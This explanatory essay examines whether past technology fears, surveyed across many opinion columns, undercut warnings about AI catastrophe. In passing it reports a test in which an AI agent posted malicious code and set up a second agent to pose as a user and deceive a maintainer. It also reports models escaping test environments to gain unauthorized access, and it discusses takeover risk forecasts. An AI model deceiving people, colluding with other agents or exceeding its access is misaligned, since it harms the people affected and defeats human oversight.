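# Past technology fears as an argument against AI catastrophe warnings

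## The warnings about AI and the terms of the dispute

Opinion writers who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe often argue from history. People also expected disaster from the printing press, electricity, computers, nuclear power, overpopulation and the year-2000 computer bug, and these writers say those fears came to little. They conclude that the current warnings about AI deserve little belief, an argument called the base-rate objection. It appeals to people partly because they can make it without knowing anything about how AI works, which is also the main complaint against it.

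The warnings concern AI catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who give these warnings expect developers to build systems more capable than any human, perhaps soon, and think such systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend. A system like that might kill people or take power from them because they stood in the way of its goals, even if it did not hate them.

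*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. The worry starts with training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model toward answers that rate highly. High ratings and real help usually go together, but a model can also learn to earn high ratings without helping. At the same event, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code on a public code-sharing site to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the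 request. The test is good evidence that current systems sometimes deceive people to complete an assigned task, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

AI systems have changed quickly. By mid-November 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Models also work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) recounts that both companies announced in the summer of 2026 that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

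### Who gives the warning, and how strongly

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Not everyone in the field agreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. The statement gave no probability or date, so people with very different levels of alarm could sign it.

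On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, reports that the post had over 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024.

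Some of the attention came from the replies of Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making models pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company was not clearly on track to a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another research lead there, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Five days after the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We need to slow down" in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

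Coxon's claim was narrower than many of the headlines about it. He reported what AI developers believe could happen, and he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake, a distinction drawn in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Forlini complained of "no proof" and no specific examples, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's remark that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Both complaints are fair, because the post told the public what some insiders think but gave it almost no way to check whether they are right. Columnists responded within days, some with lists of earlier technology fears.

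Two months later, Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by warning that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety work at a US government institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. By takeover he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in control, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would act to lower it. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon after.

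Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the coming year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. In the same interview, published in full as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Constantin writes that Christiano was influenced by the run of mathematical results and by a finding from METR, an independent evaluator, about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

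These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years. Christiano's are for loss of control, over one year and over three, and they depend on what governments and companies do. None comes from a formula, and even careful surveys of such opinions give inconsistent results. In a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when the question mentioned humanity losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways that AI could cause extinction, so the second number ought to be no higher than the first. The figures do show how strong the claim is. These people say the probability of catastrophe is far too high to accept, but hardly any say that catastrophe is certain. An uneventful year would therefore not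 refute a 10 percent forecast.

### Base rates and the two views

The columnists' reply depends on a few terms from the study of forecasting, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. Suppose a couple wants to know how long their renovation will take. They allow one week to strip out the old kitchen, one for pipes and wiring, two for cabinets, one for the worktop and tiles, and one for painting, or six weeks in total. They have taken the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and mechanisms. A neighbor then recalls ten similar renovations on the same street. Eight took longer than six weeks, and the typical job took eleven.

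Those ten kitchens are a reference class, a group of comparable past cases. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that group, so the base rate of running past six weeks is eight in ten. If the couple now expects about eleven weeks, they have taken the outside view, judging their case by the record of similar ones. They can still adjust that estimate. If their cabinets are already in the garage and most of the neighbors had to wait for theirs, nine or ten weeks may be a better guess.

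Real kitchen renovations resemble the invented ones. In one set of American figures, which Daniel Kahneman used in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and the reading-notes site Margin Notes repeats, owners expected to spend an average of $18,658 and ended up paying an average of $38,769. The overruns look milder if the reference class is home renovations of every kind. In a Houzz survey (2026) of those, 37 percent of homeowners went over budget and 35 percent came in on budget. Choosing the right reference class is hard even for kitchens, and much harder for AI.

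Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky coined the names for the two views after an embarrassing misjudgment by Kahneman himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he had everyone privately write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He ranked their own team slightly below average. He had known all this when he guessed about two years along with everyone else, but the book took eight years.

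In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman qualifies the lesson in two ways that matter for AI. He calls the accuracy of the outside view in this one case a fluke and rests his argument on more general grounds. He also treats the base rate as a baseline, "the anchor for further adjustments," which is useful if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that she is of average height for women there, but should guess higher after learning that her son plays center for his high school's basketball team.

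Writers who fear AI also accept that base rates are useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest of them, recommends using them in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past. He recommends the method only when the new task is "broadly similar" to the old ones. The two camps disagree about which past cases are similar to AI. The columnists place the AI warnings in a class of failed prophecies about technology and conclude that such prophecies rarely come true. Hinton and Christiano reason from how developers train these systems and how capable the systems are becoming, and they doubt that the printing press belongs in the same class.

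### Improbable, uninformative, or no reason to act

Replies to the warnings tend to conflate three claims: that catastrophe is improbable, that the warnings are not evidence of danger, and that no policy should follow from them. A list of failed predictions might support any of these claims, but each needs a different argument, and establishing one does not establish the others.

The claim that catastrophe is improbable is empirical. Nathan Hamiel makes it bluntly in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), calling Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous." To support the claim, a skeptic needs either a relevant base rate or an explanation of why the feared mechanism would fail.

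Whether the warnings count as evidence depends on the people who give them. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon already feared AI before he joined the companies, and that his resignation was part of an orchestrated media campaign. Goertzel also grants that the fear seems heartfelt. The evidence about Coxon's financial interests is mixed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but still holds equity in OpenAI. On the size of Coxon's audience, Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence for or against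 Coxon's warning.

Doubts about the people giving a warning can cancel its value as evidence, but they give no reason to think catastrophe less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If insiders are three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, hearing a warning should move the reader to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If they are equally likely to warn either way, the reader should stay at 5 percent. To argue for a lower figure, the skeptic needs some evidence of safety.

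The claim that no policy should follow also involves the downsides of acting. It appears in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which questions whether governments should halt progress or divert resources over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. This is a serious objection, but the danger could still be substantial. Conversely, even a small probability can justify precautions when the potential loss is large enough, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Sebastian Benthall, another skeptic, uses the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the hazard by the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He concedes that the exposure is enormous when every human life is at stake, but he objects that "AI" is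 too vague to count as a hazard and that more mundane harms are far more likely.

People who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Forlini faulted Coxon for proposing no legislation, although paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that one of Coxon's posts said a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but his plan kept model training going at a slower pace. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months, perhaps a year. He admits that few people share that view.

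## Which past fears the columns cite and what they conclude

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron makes the base-rate objection in response to warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the textbook author Stuart Russell. He notes that Einstein's committee of atomic scientists warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization," and that people in the 1960s expected automation to cause mass unemployment. Neither happened. Miron also lists experts who expected too little of a technology, such as Steve Ballmer, who as head of Microsoft said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. He concludes that people who predict catastrophe overestimate the harm and underestimate how well societies adapt. He allows that AI might be different but would bet against it.

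Many columns from 2023 to 2026 compare warnings about AI to past technology fears, but they draw different conclusions. Some conclude that AI will not kill everyone, and others that people should calm down or that governments should leave the industry alone. A few use the same history to argue that governments should take AI more seriously. Tyler Cowen, Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer have made longer arguments based on past fears.

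Some of the examples come from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper stories about the dangers of new inventions. It began as a history podcast by Jason Feifer and Louis Anslow. In a Washington Post essay about phones and social media, Feifer (2018) wrote that current worries might prove justified, but that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong." In 2023 the project applied the same reasoning to warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

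### Famine, population and oil

In spring 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Within days, Pessimists Archive published a reply. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him to the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that population growth would cause mass famine. The reply argues that the population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, but farming became efficient enough to feed them and the famines never came. It concludes that history "will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich."

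The writer compares the two men as well as their forecasts. Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was already over, and Yudkowsky has said he sees no hopeful outcomes. At 90, Ehrlich still thought he had only got the dates wrong, so the writer asks what date Yudkowsky would accept as proof that he was wrong, and predicts he will never name one. The writer also blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. By the same reasoning, the writer condemns a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI models, arguing that a pause would delay new drugs and people would die as a result. HumanProgress, a site that publishes evidence of rising living standards, reprinted the piece.

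The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) also focuses on the damage that caution can do. It criticizes Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigned against social media before he turned to AI. It argues that three earlier scares did grave harm: fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilizations in China, opposition to nuclear power raised carbon emissions, and opposition to genetically modified crops left children in poor countries to go blind or die. Because this argument is about the harm done by people's responses to past fears, it bears more on policy than on whether AI is dangerous.

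James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws the broadest conclusion. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that the alarm over AI follows a string of earlier panics, all of them mistaken. He begins with a 1964 New Republic article that announced an age of famine, and remarks that an age of obesity followed. He also cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people. He adds peak oil, the energy crisis and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. He compares that prediction with the 7 million deaths from Covid-19 in three years.

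Lewis takes for granted that the AI warnings are false and spends most of his commentary on why people make them. He suggests that the public learned from nuclear war to expect catastrophe from science, that Western societies have lost faith in their ability to manage change, and that frightening stories attract larger audiences online. He fears that laws based on the warnings would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. He thinks the real problem is how to share the wealth and leisure that AI will create.

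*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial from the conservative opinion site Issues & Insights, responded to Coxon's resignation post three days later and cited Ehrlich again. It opens with three quotations, attributed to Coxon, Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich, who in 1970 expected 100 to 200 million people a year to starve. The first quotation presents the claim that AI can kill everyone by the end of the decade as Coxon's own prediction, although the body of the editorial correctly quotes him as describing what AI developers believe. The editorial board also cites President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, and replies that American reserves alone have grown 28 percent since. The board says it would worry about AI if it had not already heard "countless predictions" of doom from experts.

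### War and nuclear weapons

Three writers trace the pattern back to the years after the First World War. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, a guest essay for The New York Times, Tyler Austin Harper (2024) describes "extinction panics", brief periods of intense pessimism about humanity's future that follow rapid changes in science, technology or politics. His main example is the 1920s. In a 1924 essay titled "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill argued that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expressed similar fears.

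People in the 1920s feared thinking machines too. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" and ended with robots wiping out humanity. Harper writes that Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, took the play so seriously when it opened in Tokyo that he set out to make benevolent robots as a defense.

Harper considers some of the old fears justified. He attributes the famine scare of the 1960s and 1970s to experts who stirred up fear, but says the nuclear fears of the Cold War came from "all-too-real threats." He objects to fatalism because people who think disaster is certain have no reason to prevent it. He points out that countries signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's essay. Harper's lesson is "not that we shouldn't be worried but that we shouldn't panic," and he calls for well-funded government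 programs and international cooperation on AI. Lewis also cites the famine scare but wants governments to do less.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects failed predictions by eminent people. After 1945, the historian Arnold Toynbee thought an even worse war was coming. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving toward a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with almost no shots fired. Mueller says people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI.

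He also objects to the form of the current warnings. Morgenthau lost credibility because he spoke with certainty, whereas people who put the risk from AI at 10 percent have been "more cagey." If everyone is still alive in ten years, Mueller writes, they can announce that they were 90 percent right.

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), the longest of these pieces, shares one precedent with Mueller's. Both quote the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who predicted between the wars that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Mueller connects the prediction with chemical weapons, but in the long passage Landau-Taylor quotes, Baldwin is talking about aircraft.

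Landau-Taylor asks why such predictions are so common. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, and only a faint precursor in the 1860s, when some intellectuals worried that coal would run out. The fear spread after 1918, and its focus changed every few decades. People first expected nuclear explosions to end civilization, then fallout, then in the 1980s a "nuclear winter," in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests. People also feared overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming.

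Landau-Taylor describes a sequence that the popular cases share. Intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the remaining caveats, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse. Landau-Taylor thinks AI fits this sequence. He accepts that a superhuman AI could be dangerous in principle, but thinks that proponents of this idea jump from "possible" to "soon." He cites as an example Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, which assumed an admittedly "relatively unrealistic path" because that path was simpler to analyze.

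These writers disagree about nuclear weapons more than about any other precedent. Lewis calls them the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat. Miron counts the scientists' 1946 warning as a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor thinks a nuclear war might kill a hundred million people and still leave a civilization that rebuilds. The Irish Times column *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) mocks fears of nuclear war, the ozone hole, climate change and AI alike as successive products of the same gloomy people. A Wall Street Journal column from late 2023, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, mentions the atom bomb in only one sentence. Its writer remarks that humanity has so far survived the bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution, and that engineers will test AI on minor decisions many times before they trust it with dangerous ones.

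### Computers and the year 2000

The main precedent in *AI*, a 2023 feature in The Critic, is the year-2000 problem (Y2K), the fear that computers would fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000. The feature's writer, who co-wrote *Free Your Mind*, a book about manipulation, recalls predictions that power plants, banks and planes would fail, and says that countries that spent nothing on the problem did about as well as those that spent millions. The writer jokes that in 23 years people went from fearing that computers were too stupid to fearing that they were too clever. The writer still expects AI to take jobs and to give companies and governments better ways of steering people's behavior, and regards extinction as a distraction from both.

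George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, cites the same event but gives the opposite explanation. Pitcher, an Anglican priest and former business journalist, worked on the bug in Britain's Cabinet Office, and he writes that planes did not crash "because we were on top of it." He also cites SATAN, a network-security program from the early years of the internet. People predicted that it would bring fraud and chaos to financial markets, and he says this did not happen because it was "a controlled tool." His third case is nuclear energy, which he thinks the public once associated with Bond villains and now accepts as clean. He concludes that regulated markets can keep AI safe too, though he admits that this will take more than unplugging it.

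In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan uses Y2K to warn about AI. She wrote in late 2023 that repairs may have prevented a disaster in 2000, and that the relief left people unprepared for the slower harm social media then did. She thinks the public is accepting AI just as passively, and wants people to treat it as a Y2K that is real.

Fear of thinking machines is much older than Y2K. The historian Stephen Mihm, writing in the Taipei Times (2023), traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Cold War films. He includes Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Nearly all of Mihm's examples are fiction, so they show how old the fear is but include few forecasts that could have failed. He concludes only that the history helps to put current reactions in perspective,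 and he grants that today's dangers "might well be new."

In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Marie Boran (2026) cites 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. She also cites "grey goo," the idea that tiny self-copying machines could consume all life. The engineer Eric Drexler raised it in a 1986 book and later wished he had never coined the term. Another example, "Frankenfood," a name for genetically modified food, began as an English professor's joke in a letter to a newspaper. Boran thinks such names cause much of the fear, and she cites research by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. She expects someone to write a column in thirty years about the great AI panic of the 2020s.

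### Everyday inventions and climate change

In *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), Toby Young writes that elites have panicked over every new technology "from the printing press to television, yet the world still turns." He gives more space to climate change, recalling Al Gore's prediction that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2014. He suspects that public intellectuals took up AI because the audience for climate alarm had shrunk, and that educated people like such warnings because the remedies create jobs for them. Apart from these precedents, he also doubts that systems like current chatbots will ever become generally intelligent.

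In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate recalls that people thought railways would cause mental breakdowns and bicycles would make women infertile, and that they blamed electricity for moral decay. Those fears faded and living standards rose, so before Covid he expected AI to follow the same pattern. He no longer relies on these examples, and now asks whether modern institutions can manage uncertainty without making it worse.

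| Writer and outlet | Date | Past fears cited | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular columnists** | | | |
| "In a Word," The Irish Times | May 2023 | Nuclear war, ozone hole, climate change | The same people have found a new doom |
| Wall Street Journal column in To Vima | Late 2023 | Atom bomb, genetic engineering, pollution | Testing will come before trust |
| Noonan, Wall Street Journal | Late 2023 | Y2K | This time the danger is real |
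| Young, The Spectator | May 2026 | Printing press to television, Arctic ice | Worry about civil rights instead |
| **Essayists and commentators** | | | |
| Mihm, Taipei Times | April 2023 | Two centuries of rebellious machines, mostly in fiction | The anxiety is old, though the dangers may be new |
| The Critic | August 2023 | Y2K, Covid-19, climate change | The real threats are job losses and manipulation |
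| The Daily Beast | 2023 | Social media, overpopulation, nuclear power, modified crops | Too much caution does harm |
| Lewis, CSIS | Undated | Famine, overpopulation, peak oil, job losses | The warnings are baseless and lead to bad laws |
| Harper, The New York Times | January 2024 | Panic of the 1920s, famine, Cold War | Take the risk seriously without panic |
| Landau-Taylor, Palladium | April 2026 | Air war, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, warming | Demand a complete argument |
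| **Newsletters and websites** | | | |
| Pessimists Archive | Spring 2023 | Overpopulation | Yudkowsky will prove as wrong as Ehrlich |
| Miron | Undated | Nuclear weapons, automation | Bet against catastrophe |
| Issues & Insights | September 2026 | Famine, oil, climate change, nuclear winter | Experts have predicted doom too often |
| Pitcher | September 2026 | SATAN, Y2K, nuclear energy | Regulated markets can keep AI safe |
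| Boran, TechCentral.ie | September 2026 | Early computers, grey goo, modified food, bicycles | The panic will pass |
| Mueller | September 2026 | World wars, nuclear war, Japan, China, terrorism | AI is the latest object of an old alarmism |

Eight of these sixteen writers mention nuclear war or nuclear weapons, and six mention overpopulation or famine. Five cite climate change, whose predicted harm is still unfolding, and three cite Y2K. Printing and electricity are stock examples in casual versions of the argument but are rare here. Young's mention of the printing press is two words long, and electricity appears only in Bate's list.

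The detailed lists of past fears come mostly from essayists and newsletter writers. Regular newspaper columnists tend to make the argument only in passing, and some skeptics don't use it. William Galston (2025), in *AI Doomsayer*, a Wall Street Journal column, calls Yudkowsky's alarm excessive because researchers at Google and elsewhere are already working on the problem. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, an Irish Times column, argues that apocalyptic talk helps the industry raise money. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats the extinction story as something the industry has imposed on everyone else. Michael Lind (2026) makes a historical comparison in his headline, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, but opens by arguing that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI.

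Other columns use history to answer fears about jobs. The Patriot Post's *Don't Fear AI* (2025) points out that John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s and John F. Kennedy in the 1960s both worried about automation, yet American unemployment in 2025 was 4.2 percent. It concedes that a prediction that has always been wrong may not stay wrong. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* is also largely about employment, despite its title, and argues that companies are hiring fewer people partly because they believe the warnings.

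### Which writers make exceptions

Landau-Taylor states the limits of arguing from past fears most clearly. He writes that readers should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction of doom "apart from the broader trend." He also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, so humanity must be closer to a real apocalypse now than in 1918. He thinks the history justifies a high standard of proof but does not show that the latest warning fails to meet it.

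Harper comes close to this position when he says that today's fears are not baseless just because they echo the 1920s, and he calls today's problems "fundamentally new." Miron concedes only that AI could be the exception. Lewis dismisses the question of whether the people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not." The Pessimists Archive writer is equally certain about the outcome, but also gives technical reasons. For example, chess computers improved by playing millions of games against themselves under fixed rules, which is not possible in the real world.

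### What changed after Coxon's post

The lists of precedents changed little between 2023 and late 2026. Both periods include Ehrlich, Y2K, nuclear war and the suggestion that AI has taken over from climate change. But in 2023 the writers mostly attacked Yudkowsky, whom Pessimists Archive dismissed as self-taught, and public campaigners such as Harris. By September 2026 they were answering a researcher who had just left Anthropic and senior colleagues who agreed with him.

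Boran calls it "a genuinely new development worth watching" that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, though she still thinks the old pattern will hold. Pitcher finds this suspicious, because frightening claims attract attention and investment. The Critic's writer had already suggested something similar in 2023, that people who called for regulation might profit from it.

The later writers also say less about what AI cannot do. In 2023 Pessimists Archive doubted that anyone was close to building a superhuman system, and the Critic's writer mocked ChatGPT's attempts at metaphysical poetry. Boran, Pitcher and Mueller don't argue that the technology is weak, so their case depends more on the historical pattern. Mueller's complaint about 10 percent forecasts is another response to the new warnings, since Hubinger had given a figure of that size in his reply to Coxon.

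When Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and his warning had little public backlash to build on, according to Fortune (2026). But by March 2026, polls showed majority opposition to data centers. The columns continued through the autumn. *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (Chris Queen, 2026), published on October 1, completes its title with "Just Like Everything Else Was Supposed To." On November 13 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Rikki Schlott, 2026), with the claim in its subtitle that technology makes lives better.

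## Three arguments from past false alarms, premise by premise

Most of the columns list failed predictions without explaining why those failures matter for AI. Readers can fill that gap in at least three ways. They can treat the failures as a track record and expect predictions about AI to fail too. They can take them as a sign that people predict doom whether or not any danger exists. Or they can conclude that nobody foresees the effects of a major technology, so a forecast of extinction deserves no more belief than any other forecast. Writers often mix these arguments, but each depends on different premises.

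### The track record

The simplest version is an induction, which extends a pattern in past cases to a new case.

1. People have often warned that something new would cause a catastrophe.
2. Nearly all of those warnings were false.
3. The warning about AI is a warning of the same kind.
4. Therefore, the warning about AI is probably false.

The argument can show only that warnings of AI catastrophe are probably false, because any number of false alarms can precede a true one. When the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this kind of argument in 2018, the blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) objected that past mistakes "can't lead us to write off all such worries." Pinker agrees. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he called annihilation by AI a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug, but he also wrote that the Y2K panic did not make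 every warning of catastrophe a false alarm. The dispute is about how strong the pattern of false alarms is and whether AI fits it.

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to a social media thread that described how people once feared coffee and suggested that fear of AI would look just as silly. He parodied the reasoning by arguing that, because someone once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, AI must be a kind of fish. A mistake about one subject is no guide to another unless some general rule connects them, and he could not find a rule that fit.

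Alexander considered two general rules that past false alarms might support. The first is that most technologies do no great harm, but people who argue this way also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that the world has never ended, so predictions of its end have a terrible record. But the overpopulation warnings predicted mass death, not extinction, and mass death has happened, in the Black Death, the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic. Neither rule explains why anyone would cite coffee, which is not a clean example of a false alarm anyway. Kings and queens worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that organizing in coffeehouses did contribute to England's Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

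Alexander answered the second premise with a list of dangers that people worried about too little until the harm was done, including tobacco, leaded gasoline, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before 1914. The premise is only about warnings, so a danger that nobody foresaw does not count against it. But some of these dangers did have early warnings. Public health scientists correctly objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when it was new. A skeptic who claims that nearly all warnings are false has to count the ones that people ignored, and those rarely appear in collections of foolish fears.

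Alexander's other objection is that a hand-picked example is almost no evidence. Suppose one person thinks that 95 of every 100 past alarms were false, and another thinks that only 50 were. A columnist looking for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the coffee story does not help settle their disagreement. If they drew one past alarm at random and it proved false, that would slightly favor the first person's estimate, by 95 to 50. Ten false alarms in ten random draws would favor it by about 600 to 1. A list of failed predictions can therefore be strong evidence, but only if its compiler did not choose them because they had failed.

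Alexander noticed that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, who thinks AI may be very dangerous, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning to people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it is also a single case, chosen for its outcome. It refutes only people who claim absolute certainty, and few do. Someone who merely thinks superintelligence is unlikely has no reason to change his mind, just as hearing about a lottery winner is no reason to expect to win.

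Alexander ended by admitting he still did not know what people who make the coffee argument are thinking. Several readers offered explanations. One suggested that the argument relies on a rule about the people who give warnings, and has little to do with technology. Under this rule, most threats come to nothing if the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. The reader compared such people to a lightning-rod salesman in a Herman Melville story, who frightens householders about storms. The rule is sensible and explains why people put coffee and overpopulation on the same list, but it applies less well to AI than it might seem. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly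 permanent and severe. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

Other readers narrowed the past cases to long-range predictions of catastrophe by experts. That removes coffee, and it also removes several of Alexander's counterexamples, because nobody predicted the Black Death or AIDS years ahead. The record of these expert predictions does look poor. Mueller quotes H. G. Wells saying that the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand, and the American ambassador Joseph Grew saying that war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world." These were serious people making definite claims about enormous harms, so their predictions are better evidence than a king's opinion of coffee. But Mueller chose his examples too, and most of them concern war between great powers, which depends more on government decisions than on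 how a machine behaves.

In a video response to Alexander, the podcasters Malcolm and Simone Collins compare accurate and inaccurate doomsday predictions of the past and argue that AI fears resemble the inaccurate ones. One sign of a legitimate concern, in their view, is that it comes with solutions people can act on. Comparing the features of true and false warnings is a better method than adding examples, but this feature is a doubtful test. Plague was a real threat in the 14th century even though people had no remedy for it. Many people who warn about AI also propose remedies, including pauses in training.

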